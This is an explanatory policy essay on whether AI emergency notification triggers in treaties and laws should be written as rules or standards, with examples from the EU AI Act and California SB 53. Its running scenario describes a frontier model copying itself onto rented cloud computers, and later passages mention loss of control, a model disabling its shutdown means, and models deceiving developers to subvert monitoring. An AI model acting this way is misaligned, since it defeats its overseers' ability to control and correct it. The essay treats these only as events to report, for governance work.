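# Rules versus standards in drafting AI emergency notification triggers

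## What an emergency notification trigger has to do

An emergency notification trigger is the clause in a law or treaty that specifies when someone must report a dangerous event. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents contains one, as do the International Health Regulations (IHR), under which states notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of disease outbreaks. More recently, legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written triggers for artificial intelligence that bind companies rather than states.

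The notifier is whoever must decide whether an event meets the trigger's condition and then send the report. Notifiers usually have little time and poor information, and often have their own reasons to stay quiet, so the wording has to work in those circumstances.

### From event to declaration

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a way for governments to test whether they could respond to an AI crisis. One of their scenarios can illustrate how a report would travel. In this scenario, a developer has trained but not released a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and the model copies itself out of the developer's systems onto rented cloud computers.

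Detection happens when somebody notices the event, perhaps the developer's security staff or the cloud company. Assessment comes next, when people work out what has happened and compare it with the trigger's wording. They can make an honest mistake at this step because an AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage, as Jon Truby points out in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*.

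If the assessors conclude that the event meets the condition, they must send a notification. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying event. It describes information sharing as a looser, continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The recipient of a notification then verifies it by asking for logs, questioning the notifier or checking with other governments. Last, if the regime provides for it, an international body issues a declaration, a public decision that an emergency exists.

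The trigger comes between assessment and notification, but it also affects the earlier steps, because nobody can apply a condition without the relevant facts. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria to ten AI incidents. They concluded that triggers depend on two earlier layers, observable data and agreed definitions of harm. A threshold that needs data no one holds will never trigger a notification, however well it is drafted.

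Notification is a separate step from declaration, and its threshold can be much lower. Under the IHR, a state notifies the WHO of an event, but only the WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. Most notifications never lead to a declaration. A notification can be confidential, provisional and easy to withdraw, whereas a declaration can move markets and close borders. If drafters set the notification threshold at the level of a declared emergency, reports will tend to arrive too late to be of much use. Truby asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and at present no international body has that job.

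### Silence and false alarms

A notifier can stay silent about a real emergency, or it can send an alert about a minor event. Both problems came up when The Future Society, a policy non-profit, brought 36 experts from 12 countries together in London in December 2025. Participants, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), thought that reporting duties can be under-inclusive, missing near misses and early warning signs, or over-inclusive, burying the recipient in noise. (A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could easily have done a lot.)

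The standard measures for the two errors come from medical testing. In a hypothetical year, officials assess 1,000 AI events, of which 20 warrant notification.

| | Trigger catches it | Trigger leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event warrants notification | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Event needs no notification | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of events warranting notification that the trigger catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of events not warranting notification that the trigger leaves out, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of notified events that warranted notification, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

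So nearly three alerts in four are needless, even though the trigger sorts each kind of event correctly at least nine times in ten. The cause is rarity. Write *p* for the share of all events that warrant notification, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. Then:

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

If only 2 events in 1,000 warrant notification, the same trigger has a positive predictive value of about 3.5%.

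Drafters can buy fewer false alarms by raising the bar, at a price. Suppose a stricter clause catches 12 of the 20 serious events and lets through only 10 minor ones. Positive predictive value doubles to about 55%, and the recipient gets 39 fewer needless alerts, but six more serious events pass in silence. The stricter clause is better only if a missed emergency costs less than six and a half needless alerts, which is hard to believe of an escaped model. (This treats every needless alert as equally costly. In practice the fiftieth probably does more damage than the first, since by then the recipients may have stopped reading closely.)

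Missed events are also harder to measure than false alarms. Every alert leaves a record, so outsiders can follow it up and estimate positive predictive value. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate, because nobody keeps a list of the events that went unreported. A regime's critics will therefore tend to have better evidence about its false alarms than about the events it missed. In the stress test by Gomez and colleagues, the criteria sorted the ten incidents into five for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three to discard, but there was likewise no independent answer key to check these results against. The test can show where criteria break down, but it gives little evidence of how often they do.

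### What people mean by an AI emergency

All of this assumes some agreement on which events warrant notification. For AI, there is only partial agreement, and "AI emergency" has no settled legal meaning.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) comes closest to providing a common vocabulary. In The Future Society's summary, an AI incident is one or more events in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to harm, even indirectly. The harm can be to people's health, rights or property, to the environment, or to the running of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. The OECD also proposed terms for more severe events, including "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster", which its post *Name it to tame it* lists. In a 2025 explainer for The Future Society, M. L. M. Nguyen distinguished AI incidents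 from AI emergencies and AI crises, and argued that governments should make preparing for crises a goal in its own right.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, describes the forms a crisis could take. Cascading AI failures might freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons might cross agreed red lines, or a model failure might reveal that people had less control than they thought. Wilkinson and colleagues expect such crises to spread from one domain to another, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic. Chinese authorities already recognise AI incidents as a potential source of catastrophe comparable to natural disasters, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025).

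In these accounts, an AI system helps cause harm that is serious or could become so. Gomez and colleagues add whether containing the event takes international coordination, which is the element that matters most for notifying other states. Severity alone does not determine this, because an event at the lowest level of Mengesha and colleagues' three-level scale (systemic or national, global catastrophic, existential) could stay inside one country. A workable definition of an emergency is therefore an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system is causing, or may soon cause, serious harm that one country cannot contain alone.

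The phrase "or may soon cause" is contentious. Under the OECD's definitions, the escaped model is a hazard and becomes an incident only once it has harmed somebody or something. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise defines an AI incident by its consequences. A treaty that required states to give notice of "AI incidents" in either sense would not cover the escaped model during the hours when a warning would be most useful.

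Slow, diffuse harm is hard to cover with an emergency trigger. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. This problem has no onset or end, so a trigger that covered it would always be active. It may well call for regulation, but an emergency clause seems the wrong tool unless it is triggered by a sudden change in the rate.

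### Whether states already owe such a duty

As of December 2026, no treaty known to be in force requires states in general to notify each other or an international body of an AI emergency.

Some older duties would cover particular AI emergencies. If somebody used an AI system to make a pathogen, the resulting outbreak could still fall under the IHR, which cover both natural and deliberate outbreaks, though the duty would depend on the disease and not on the use of AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) surveyed instruments about AI itself, from the OECD's 2019 principles to the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, and found that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the UN, the OECD, the EU, the G20 and other forums and judged that none yet looked well suited to managing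 a global AI crisis.

The closest approach so far is bilateral. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House wrote that they had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com quotes both sentences in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither sentence contains a trigger, a deadline or an obligation to use the channel.

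*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a plan for a U.S.-China channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the governments were still developing it. Such a channel lets one government warn the other but leaves each to decide when to do so.

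### Companies and states as notifiers

There is no general treaty to study, so most of the direct evidence on AI reporting concerns companies that report to their own governments. That evidence applies only partly to states.

Regulators can penalise a company for failing to report. The reporting article of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and California's SB 53 since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Companies still have reasons to keep quiet. The experts at The Future Society's meeting listed reputational damage, legal liability and regulatory scrutiny, and some thought that a punitive regime discourages disclosure altogether. Gomez and colleagues argue that, for most types of incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the hazard before it does harm, but have the least institutional incentive to report it.

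A state's own officials mostly decide whether the facts meet the trigger, and if they decide wrongly, usually nobody can overrule or fine them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that international institutions lack enforcement power. Verification is weak for a similar reason. They argue that China cannot accept checks that would give third parties access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and that the United States sees no need for international constraints on an industry it can regulate at home. The same vague phrase therefore gives a government more discretion than it gives a company.

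States also depend on companies for the facts. Chatham House points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. If companies report 80% of the events they should (again an invented figure), and governments pass on half of those reports, other states hear about 40% of the events. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable domestic arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

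A government sometimes learns of an AI incident before the developer does. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, describe state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence work and investigative journalism. A government that learns of an incident through intelligence work may hesitate to notify others because the report would reveal how it found out.

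So company reporting is decent evidence on whether people can apply a given wording to messy facts under time pressure, but weak evidence on whether a government will report an emergency when doing so is against its interest. The record of disease and nuclear notification is more relevant to that second question.

### Two ways to write the clause

Suppose negotiators are drafting an AI treaty. One delegation proposes: "A state shall notify when an AI system has killed or seriously injured over 50 people, or has done over $1 billion of damage to property." (The figures come from California's statute.) Another proposes: "A state shall notify any AI event that may cause significant transboundary harm." The first is a rule, which means its content is fixed before anyone acts. The second is a standard, whose content people largely work out afterward.

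Six hours after copying itself onto rented computers, the model has hurt no one and damaged nothing. Under the numerical clause, the state does not have to send a notification, and anyone with the casualty and damage figures can confirm this. Under the other clause, it probably does, but its officials can tell themselves, perhaps sincerely, that the harm is not yet likely enough or not yet significant.

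## The difference between a rule and a standard

The two clauses differ in when someone decides what they cover. The delegation that proposed a figure of 50 casualties decided this during negotiations, while the delegation that proposed "significant transboundary harm" left most of the decision for later. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of how to write laws, distinguishes rules from standards solely by this timing. With a standard, a court usually makes the later decision.

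Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates this with water pollution. A government can publish a list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply. Or it can ban the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether that particular substance was hazardous. Under the list, officials have to study the chemicals before they publish anything. Under the ban, a factory owner has to guess what a court will conclude, and the court then has to work it out for itself. (This is why Kaplow expects rules to pay off when the same situation keeps recurring.)

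### A matter of degree

Most laws fall somewhere between these extremes. A ban on hazardous releases becomes more like a rule if it includes a partial list of hazardous substances or criteria for identifying them. It can also become more like a rule without any change to its text. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, the ban works almost as if lawmakers had written the study's results into it.

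Courts can make a standard more like a rule, and vice versa. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. If a court finds that an apartment without heat violates the law, and later courts treat that ruling as settling the matter for every unheated apartment, the standard now contains a rule that apartments must have heat. A speed limit can become more like a standard if judges keep excusing drivers who had good reasons to exceed 65 miles per hour, because the number gradually stops determining who has broken the law.

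An AI treaty's duty to notify "significant harm" could shift in the same way. It would start close to a standard, but would become more like a rule if the treaty's secretariat published twenty worked examples and governments came to rely on them.

### Detail, wording and legal force

Rules can be complicated, although people often assume that rules are simple and standards are subtle. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver wrote one law on pilot retirement in several ways. One version grounds every commercial pilot at 60. Another, a standard, grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit and the tables are both rules, since lawmakers fix their content in advance, but the tables are far more complicated.

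Kaplow argues that, in practice, rules are often more detailed than standards. Tax codes draw many more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay. People who believe standards are more finely tuned are imagining a decision-maker with unlimited time.

Suppose a treaty annex sorts AI incidents by kind of system (three kinds), kind of harm (four) and how far the harm has spread (three stages), and states whether notification is required for each of the 36 combinations. A rival draft says only "significant harm". The rival draft lets officials weigh everything, but a duty officer with two hours to decide may ask only whether anyone is hurt and whether the system is still running. Those two yes-or-no questions produce four combinations, so the annex, though it seems more rigid, distinguishes nine times as many situations as the officer does. Some of its 36 answers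 may still be wrong. A court with a year to decide might draw finer distinctions than either, but too late to help the duty officer. Kaplow notes that such refinements affect behavior only to the extent that people can predict them.

Another definition relies on vocabulary. *How to Do Things with Standards* describes a rule as a norm in relatively precise, descriptive terms, and a standard as one in evaluative or vague terms that call for judgment. This usually matches Kaplow's definition, but not always. Diver observes that if everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague version would be as clear as the number. Precise wording can also leave questions open. "Over $1 billion of damage to property" seems precise, but if the negotiators never settled whether corrupted data counts as property, somebody will have to settle it during an emergency.

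Kaplow's definition is more useful to a notifier, because officials six hours into an emergency need to know what the clause covers. Negotiators still have good reason to care about the treaty's wording, because they control it and can only hope that helpful guidance will develop later.

Whether a clause is a rule or a standard does not determine whether it is binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three features of international agreements: obligation (whether the agreement is legally binding), precision, and delegation (whether states have authorized third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply it). These can vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, though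 most of its commitments were general. Washington and Beijing could agree on an exact casualty threshold for using their AI incident channel without either accepting any duty to use it.

### Why every rule misfits its purpose

A rule uses a general category to serve some underlying purpose, and the two never match perfectly. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains why in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude bears. Better drafting can reduce such errors but not eliminate them, since even a rule that fits perfectly when lawmakers write it may fail in circumstances nobody imagined.

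On Schauer's account, the restaurant's sign is a rule if people follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If the staff instead decide each case by what best serves that purpose, the sign is only a rule of thumb.

Under the 50-casualty clause, a state would have to notify others if a ferry steered by an AI system ran aground in its home harbor and seriously injured 60 people, even though no other country was in danger or needed to help. Yet the state could stay silent about the escaped model. Officials who treated the figure as a rule of thumb would report the model and not the ferry accident, which would be better in both cases. But officials with worse judgment, or with something to hide, would have the same freedom.

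These two kinds of error are not equally easy to fix. The clause does not stop a state from reporting an event below the threshold, so a willing government can make up for an under-inclusive trigger by itself, although other governments can't demand the report. Under-inclusiveness therefore causes most of its harm when the notifier is reluctant, and reluctant notifiers are the main reason to have a binding duty.

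Standards can also misfit their purpose when applied. Korobkin notes that adjudicators make mistakes and sometimes decide that getting a case exactly right isn't worth the effort. A rule's errors are at least partly visible in its text before any case arises, while a standard's errors depend heavily on who applies it.

### When the notifier fills in the standard

Kaplow's account of standards involves a lawmaker, a person who acts, and an adjudicator. A factory owner who reads the word "hazardous" is trying to predict the adjudicator's decision, because the owner's own opinion of what the word means doesn't determine the outcome.

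Without an adjudicator, there is no decision to predict, and the owner's opinion is final. A government is often in roughly this position when it considers whether an AI event "may cause significant transboundary harm". Its officials interpret the phrase first, within hours and perhaps with facts that no other government has, and they may be the only ones who ever interpret it. Abbott and colleagues consider this normal in most areas of international relations, where the states that a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves and no central legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. They offer this as a generalization about international law, and it doesn't establish how often disputes about notification reach a court.

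Schauer compares a police officer who must ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one who has orders to "ensure safe driving". The second officer also decides what "safe" means, and so has more power. In both cases, though, the officer and the driver are different people. Under an open notification clause that no court reviews, the party bound by the clause decides whether it has to notify anyone.

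Lawyers call a clause self-judging when the state it binds also decides whether the facts meet its condition. Abbott and colleagues discuss two older emergency clauses that differ in this respect. The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict certain rights during a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and the convention's institutions, including a court, supervise how they use this power. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests allows a state to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Both phrases are open-ended, but only the European convention lets another body reject a government's interpretation.

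The withdrawal clause still constrains states somewhat. Its drafters included it partly for that purpose, because states might otherwise have claimed an unconditional right to leave. A government that wants to use the clause has to argue that something extraordinary has happened. This kind of constraint is probably weaker for notification. A state has to leave a treaty openly, but if it decides not to notify, other governments may never learn that there was anything to explain.

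In a preliminary draft, *Rules and Standards in International Law*, Bodansky (2003) suggests that a state will prefer a rule when it is thinking mainly about what others must do, and a standard when it is thinking mainly about its own obligations. Under a treaty on AI emergencies, every state might have to give warnings and might also receive them, so the same delegation could reasonably want both a rule and a standard.

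Much of the theory still applies when no court is involved. Because rules generalize, they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should, whoever applies them. Knowing a clause's content in advance is probably even more valuable to a notifier than to a factory owner, who can usually postpone a release and consult a lawyer.

A notification standard would gain less clarity from use than a standard applied by courts. In Korobkin's example, "habitable" acquired a firmer meaning because a court ruled on it and later courts followed the ruling. A government's private decision not to notify sets no precedent. The events that states do report could still build up a body of practice, but it would leave out the cases in which officials read the clause most narrowly. Published guidance might fill part of the gap, since Kaplow observes that public statements by enforcement agencies also guide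 later behavior to some degree.

The theory's predictions about caution are also doubtful here. Economic analysis predicts that risk-averse people who are unsure what a standard requires will comply by a wide margin, which for a notifier would mean reporting too much. But this prediction depends on a penalty for failing to comply. Without one, a cautious official may worry more about the embarrassment of a false alarm.

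Korobkin gives a psychological reason to expect too little compliance with standards. People tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favor, a tendency called self-serving bias. In one set of experiments, participants received the same facts about a lawsuit, and some played the plaintiff while others played the defendant. Each side thought the facts favored it. Officials may likewise sincerely conclude that an escaped model is not yet a "significant" danger when that conclusion suits them. Because the participants were playing litigants, the experiments are decent evidence that governments would err in this direction but poor evidence of how much.

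Reviewing the decision later may produce the opposite error. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and Korobkin suggests that this hindsight bias could lead adjudicators to apply standards over-inclusively. A panel reviewing an AI disaster might find it obvious that the officials on duty should have known six hours in, even if they had good reason to be unsure at the time.

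Rules only partly solve the problem of states judging for themselves whether they must notify. With a numerical trigger, officials still have to establish the facts, and can undercount or avoid looking. The number mostly removes arguments about meaning, so anyone else with the facts can check the decision. Foreign journalists can often count the casualties in a ferry accident, but they would find it much harder to count copies of a model on rented computers. A numerical trigger therefore constrains a state more when it depends on something outsiders can see.

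### Four clauses on the scale

The table compares four ways to write a trigger, all invented for illustration, and applies each to the escaped model after six hours.

| Clause: a state shall... | What negotiators fix in advance | What the notifier still decides | Must the state report the escaped model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number:** notify when an AI system has killed or seriously injured over 50 people | The kind and amount of harm | How many people the system has harmed | No |
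| **Closed list:** notify when a model copies itself outside its developer's control, somebody steals a model's weights, or an AI system shuts down a national power grid | The kinds of event | Whether the event is on the list | Yes |
| **List of factors:** decide whether to notify by considering the severity of the event, its spread across borders, its novelty, and whether anyone can stop the system | Which facts are relevant | How much each factor counts, and how much is enough | Unclear |
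| **Open phrase:** notify any AI event that may cause significant transboundary harm | Very little | What "may", "significant" and "harm" cover | Probably, but officials can argue otherwise |

The numerical threshold and the closed list are both close to pure rules, though neither is entirely one. For example, officials might disagree about whether a model is "outside its developer's control" if the developer can still delete some of its copies. The list covers the escaped model only because its drafters thought of that event, and a numerical threshold could cover it too if it counted unauthorized copies instead of casualties.

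The list of factors looks more precise than it is. Korobkin classes such tests as closer to standards than to rules, because they identify the relevant facts but not how to weigh them. They do help in easy cases, such as when none of the factors is present. Diver is more critical, arguing that telling officials to consider a pilot's age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience adds little clarity to "unreasonable risk" if nobody specifies what those terms mean or how much each one counts. The drafters could turn the clause into a rule with a small change, by defining each factor and requiring notification whenever any two are present.

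The open phrase is close to a pure standard, although the word "transboundary" does at least exclude harm that stays within one country.

A catalog, as Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) use the term in *Catalogs*, falls between the closed list and the list of factors. It lists specific items and then adds words such as "and the like". Their example is a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. A court can't excuse somebody who leaves a dog there, however good the reason. It can extend the ban to rabbits if people ordinarily keep them as pets, but not to an alligator just because alligators also suffer in hot cars. An AI catalog might cover a model copying itself outside its developer's control, the theft of a model's weights, "or a similar loss of control over a model". That would probably include a model that disabled its developer's means of shutting it down.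 It would not include a market panic caused by AI trading systems that were working as designed, however much damage the panic did.

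## What existing AI laws say must be reported

Legislators have so far mostly defined AI notification triggers as short lists of harms, some precise and some open-ended. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are the main examples in force. Both bind companies, although one paragraph of the EU act also puts a duty on states.

### What counts as serious in Europe

Under the AI Act, companies have to report a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

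- the death of a person, or serious harm to somebody's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Every item requires something bad to have happened already, so a company doesn't have to report a hazard that hasn't yet harmed anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system, which is partly fair because one death can alert regulators to a fault in every other copy of the same product.

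Death is the only item close to a pure rule, but someone still has to judge whether the AI system caused it. The European Commission would count a system as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. In one of its examples, a system misreads a medical scan, leading a physician to choose the wrong treatment. To decide whether to report, the company has to estimate what the physician would have done otherwise.

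The other items depend on standards, chiefly the word "serious". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to build a reporting process around them. The Commission's draft was meant to help, and for health it provides a list that a duty officer could use. Conditions that count as serious include a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, and a temporary loss of some bodily function.

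The guidance on property is less successful. The European Commission proposes that damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and that it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A €1,000 laptop ruined by an AI system would therefore qualify, but €15 million of damage to a €400 million satellite would not, because 5% of the satellite's price is €20 million. Under a footnote in the draft, companies should also consider the monetary value of the harm, which would favor the opposite result in both cases.

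The European Commission's proposed guidance would make the trigger for fundamental rights less precise. The act covers any breach of the relevant obligations and doesn't use the word "serious" here. The Commission worried that authorities would receive too many unnecessary reports, so it proposed to limit reporting to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Guidance usually makes a standard more like a rule, as Kaplow observed of courts that rely on a government study, but this guidance would require companies to make two extra judgments, about significance and scale.

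Infrastructure has the most demanding test, because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The European Commission sets a low bar for seriousness, which can include "disruption in social and economic activities". Its examples of irreversibility are much narrower, such as when the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure or has lost records that nobody can reconstruct. If an AI system blacked out a country for three days and engineers then fully restored the grid, the blackout would not meet this test, though any deaths it caused would be reportable on their own. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a much lower threshold and covers an incident that "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption to a service.

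The act also leaves many incidents to other laws. The European Commission interprets it as requiring companies whose AI systems help run power, water or road traffic to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because NIS2 and a related directive already cover disruption in those sectors. If a system for rationing electricity kept cutting off poor neighborhoods, its provider would report this under the AI Act, but a blackout of the whole city would be reported under the other directives. A similar rule applies to AI in medical devices, so the misread scan probably wouldn't have to be reported under the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that no single authority necessarily sees every serious AI incident.

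The Commission published the draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). No final version is known to have been published, though the act set a deadline of 2 August 2025.

### Deadlines, and a duty on states

Article 73 (published at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a company to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. The company must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident at the latest. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

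The reporting deadlines are rules, but deciding when each one starts requires judgment. This matters most for infrastructure damage, because operators may not know after two days whether they can repair it. The European Commission would have unsure operators send an initial report anyway, which in practice lowers the threshold from irreversible to possibly irreversible damage.

One paragraph of Article 73 is unusually close to the kind of clause a treaty would need, in that it requires a state to report to an international body. When a national authority learns of a serious incident, it must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken any action. The paragraph sets no further threshold, so officials can't withhold a report because they think the incident is too small to matter abroad.

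This is limited evidence for a global treaty, because EU members have accepted a court that can rule against them and the authority mostly passes on what companies have told it. The paragraph applies even if the incident doesn't threaten another country, and it doesn't require anyone to warn the other member states. The European Commission's draft guidance still had only a one-line note on an alert system for other authorities.

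### Whether Article 73 binds anyone yet

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the reporting duty as in force from that day. But the article binds only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and legislators have postponed the part of the act that classifies systems as high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when the classification rules and most of the duties attached to them apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The regulation did not change the date for Article 73, but until the classification applies, it is hard to see which company has to file a report. This is an inference from how the provisions fit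 together, and a regulator could read them differently.

The gap may last longer for older systems. The European Union exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool sold in 2026 and never redesigned might never come under Article 73. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

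### General-purpose models

Article 55 sets a separate duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as having "systemic risk". They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. This duty has applied since August 2025, the date *Article 113* sets for the whole chapter on general-purpose models.

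The trigger is not entirely clear, because Article 55 concerns AI models but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The European Commission acknowledges this and refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the act.

The code replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Signatories have 2, 5, 10 or 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Article 3(49) does not list such breaches, so the code comes closer than the statute to covering the escaped model from the first section,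 which had harmed nobody.

It is less clear whether the developer would have a legal duty to report that model. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect", as the European Union puts it in the Omnibus, and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the act. A developer could argue that the code goes beyond what Article 55 requires. As act legal notes, the Commission's template for these reports states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the fear of liability that experts raised at The Future Society's meeting.

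### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. (A figure for training compute decides which models count as frontier models.)

| Condition in the statute | Harm that must already have happened | What the developer still has to judge |
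|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | "death or bodily injury" | Whether the access led to the injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | Whether the model "materially" contributed |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "death or bodily injury" | What counts as loss of control |
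| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | None | Whether this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

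When harm has already happened, these figures work almost like a rule, because people can count casualties and add up losses. Deception can be reportable even if nobody has been hurt, so the developer must judge whether the model's conduct shows that a disaster of that size has become materially more likely. The figures set the size of the disaster but not how much more likely it has to be, and the statute doesn't define "material" or "materially", which the developer must interpret to make that judgment.

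The deception clause also excludes conduct in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exclusion, developers who deliberately provoke deception in tests would have to report their own experiments. The clause leaves open whether developers must report a model that deceives them during a test of something else.

Two of the California conditions set a low threshold for harm, requiring only "bodily injury". A developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it even if the only harm is a bruise. But if a foreign intelligence service steals the model's weights and nobody is hurt, neither condition is met. A thief may need months to put stolen weights to use, so injury is a poor test of when developers should notify the state.

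A developer usually has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This faster duty depends on the same definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes without deceiving anybody, and engineers think it could disable a hospital network tomorrow. The escape has not yet caused an injury, so it is not a critical safety incident and the 24-hour duty does not apply. The drafters could have avoided this by defining the urgent cases separately.

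California also has a trigger that depends only on the calendar, so nobody has to decide whether an event was serious enough to report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Three months is far too slow for an emergency, but the summaries might help officials understand a later report.

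### The space between trivial and catastrophic

The table applies both definitions to five invented events. It assumes that the law covers the company and the model, though in Europe deciding whether it does is often harder than applying the definition.

| Event | Serious incident under the AI Act's Article 3(49)? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself onto rented computers; no harm yet | No | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
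| The developer loses control of a model, and one person is bruised | Probably not, since the harm is not serious | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model, which does $900 million of damage to property but injures nobody | Yes, if the damage counts as serious | No, unless the model also deceived its developer |
| An AI system blacks out a country for three days; engineers fully restore the grid and nobody is hurt | Probably not, since the disruption is reversible | Probably not |
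| An AI system makes an ordinary steering error and runs a ferry aground, seriously injuring 60 people | Yes | Probably not |

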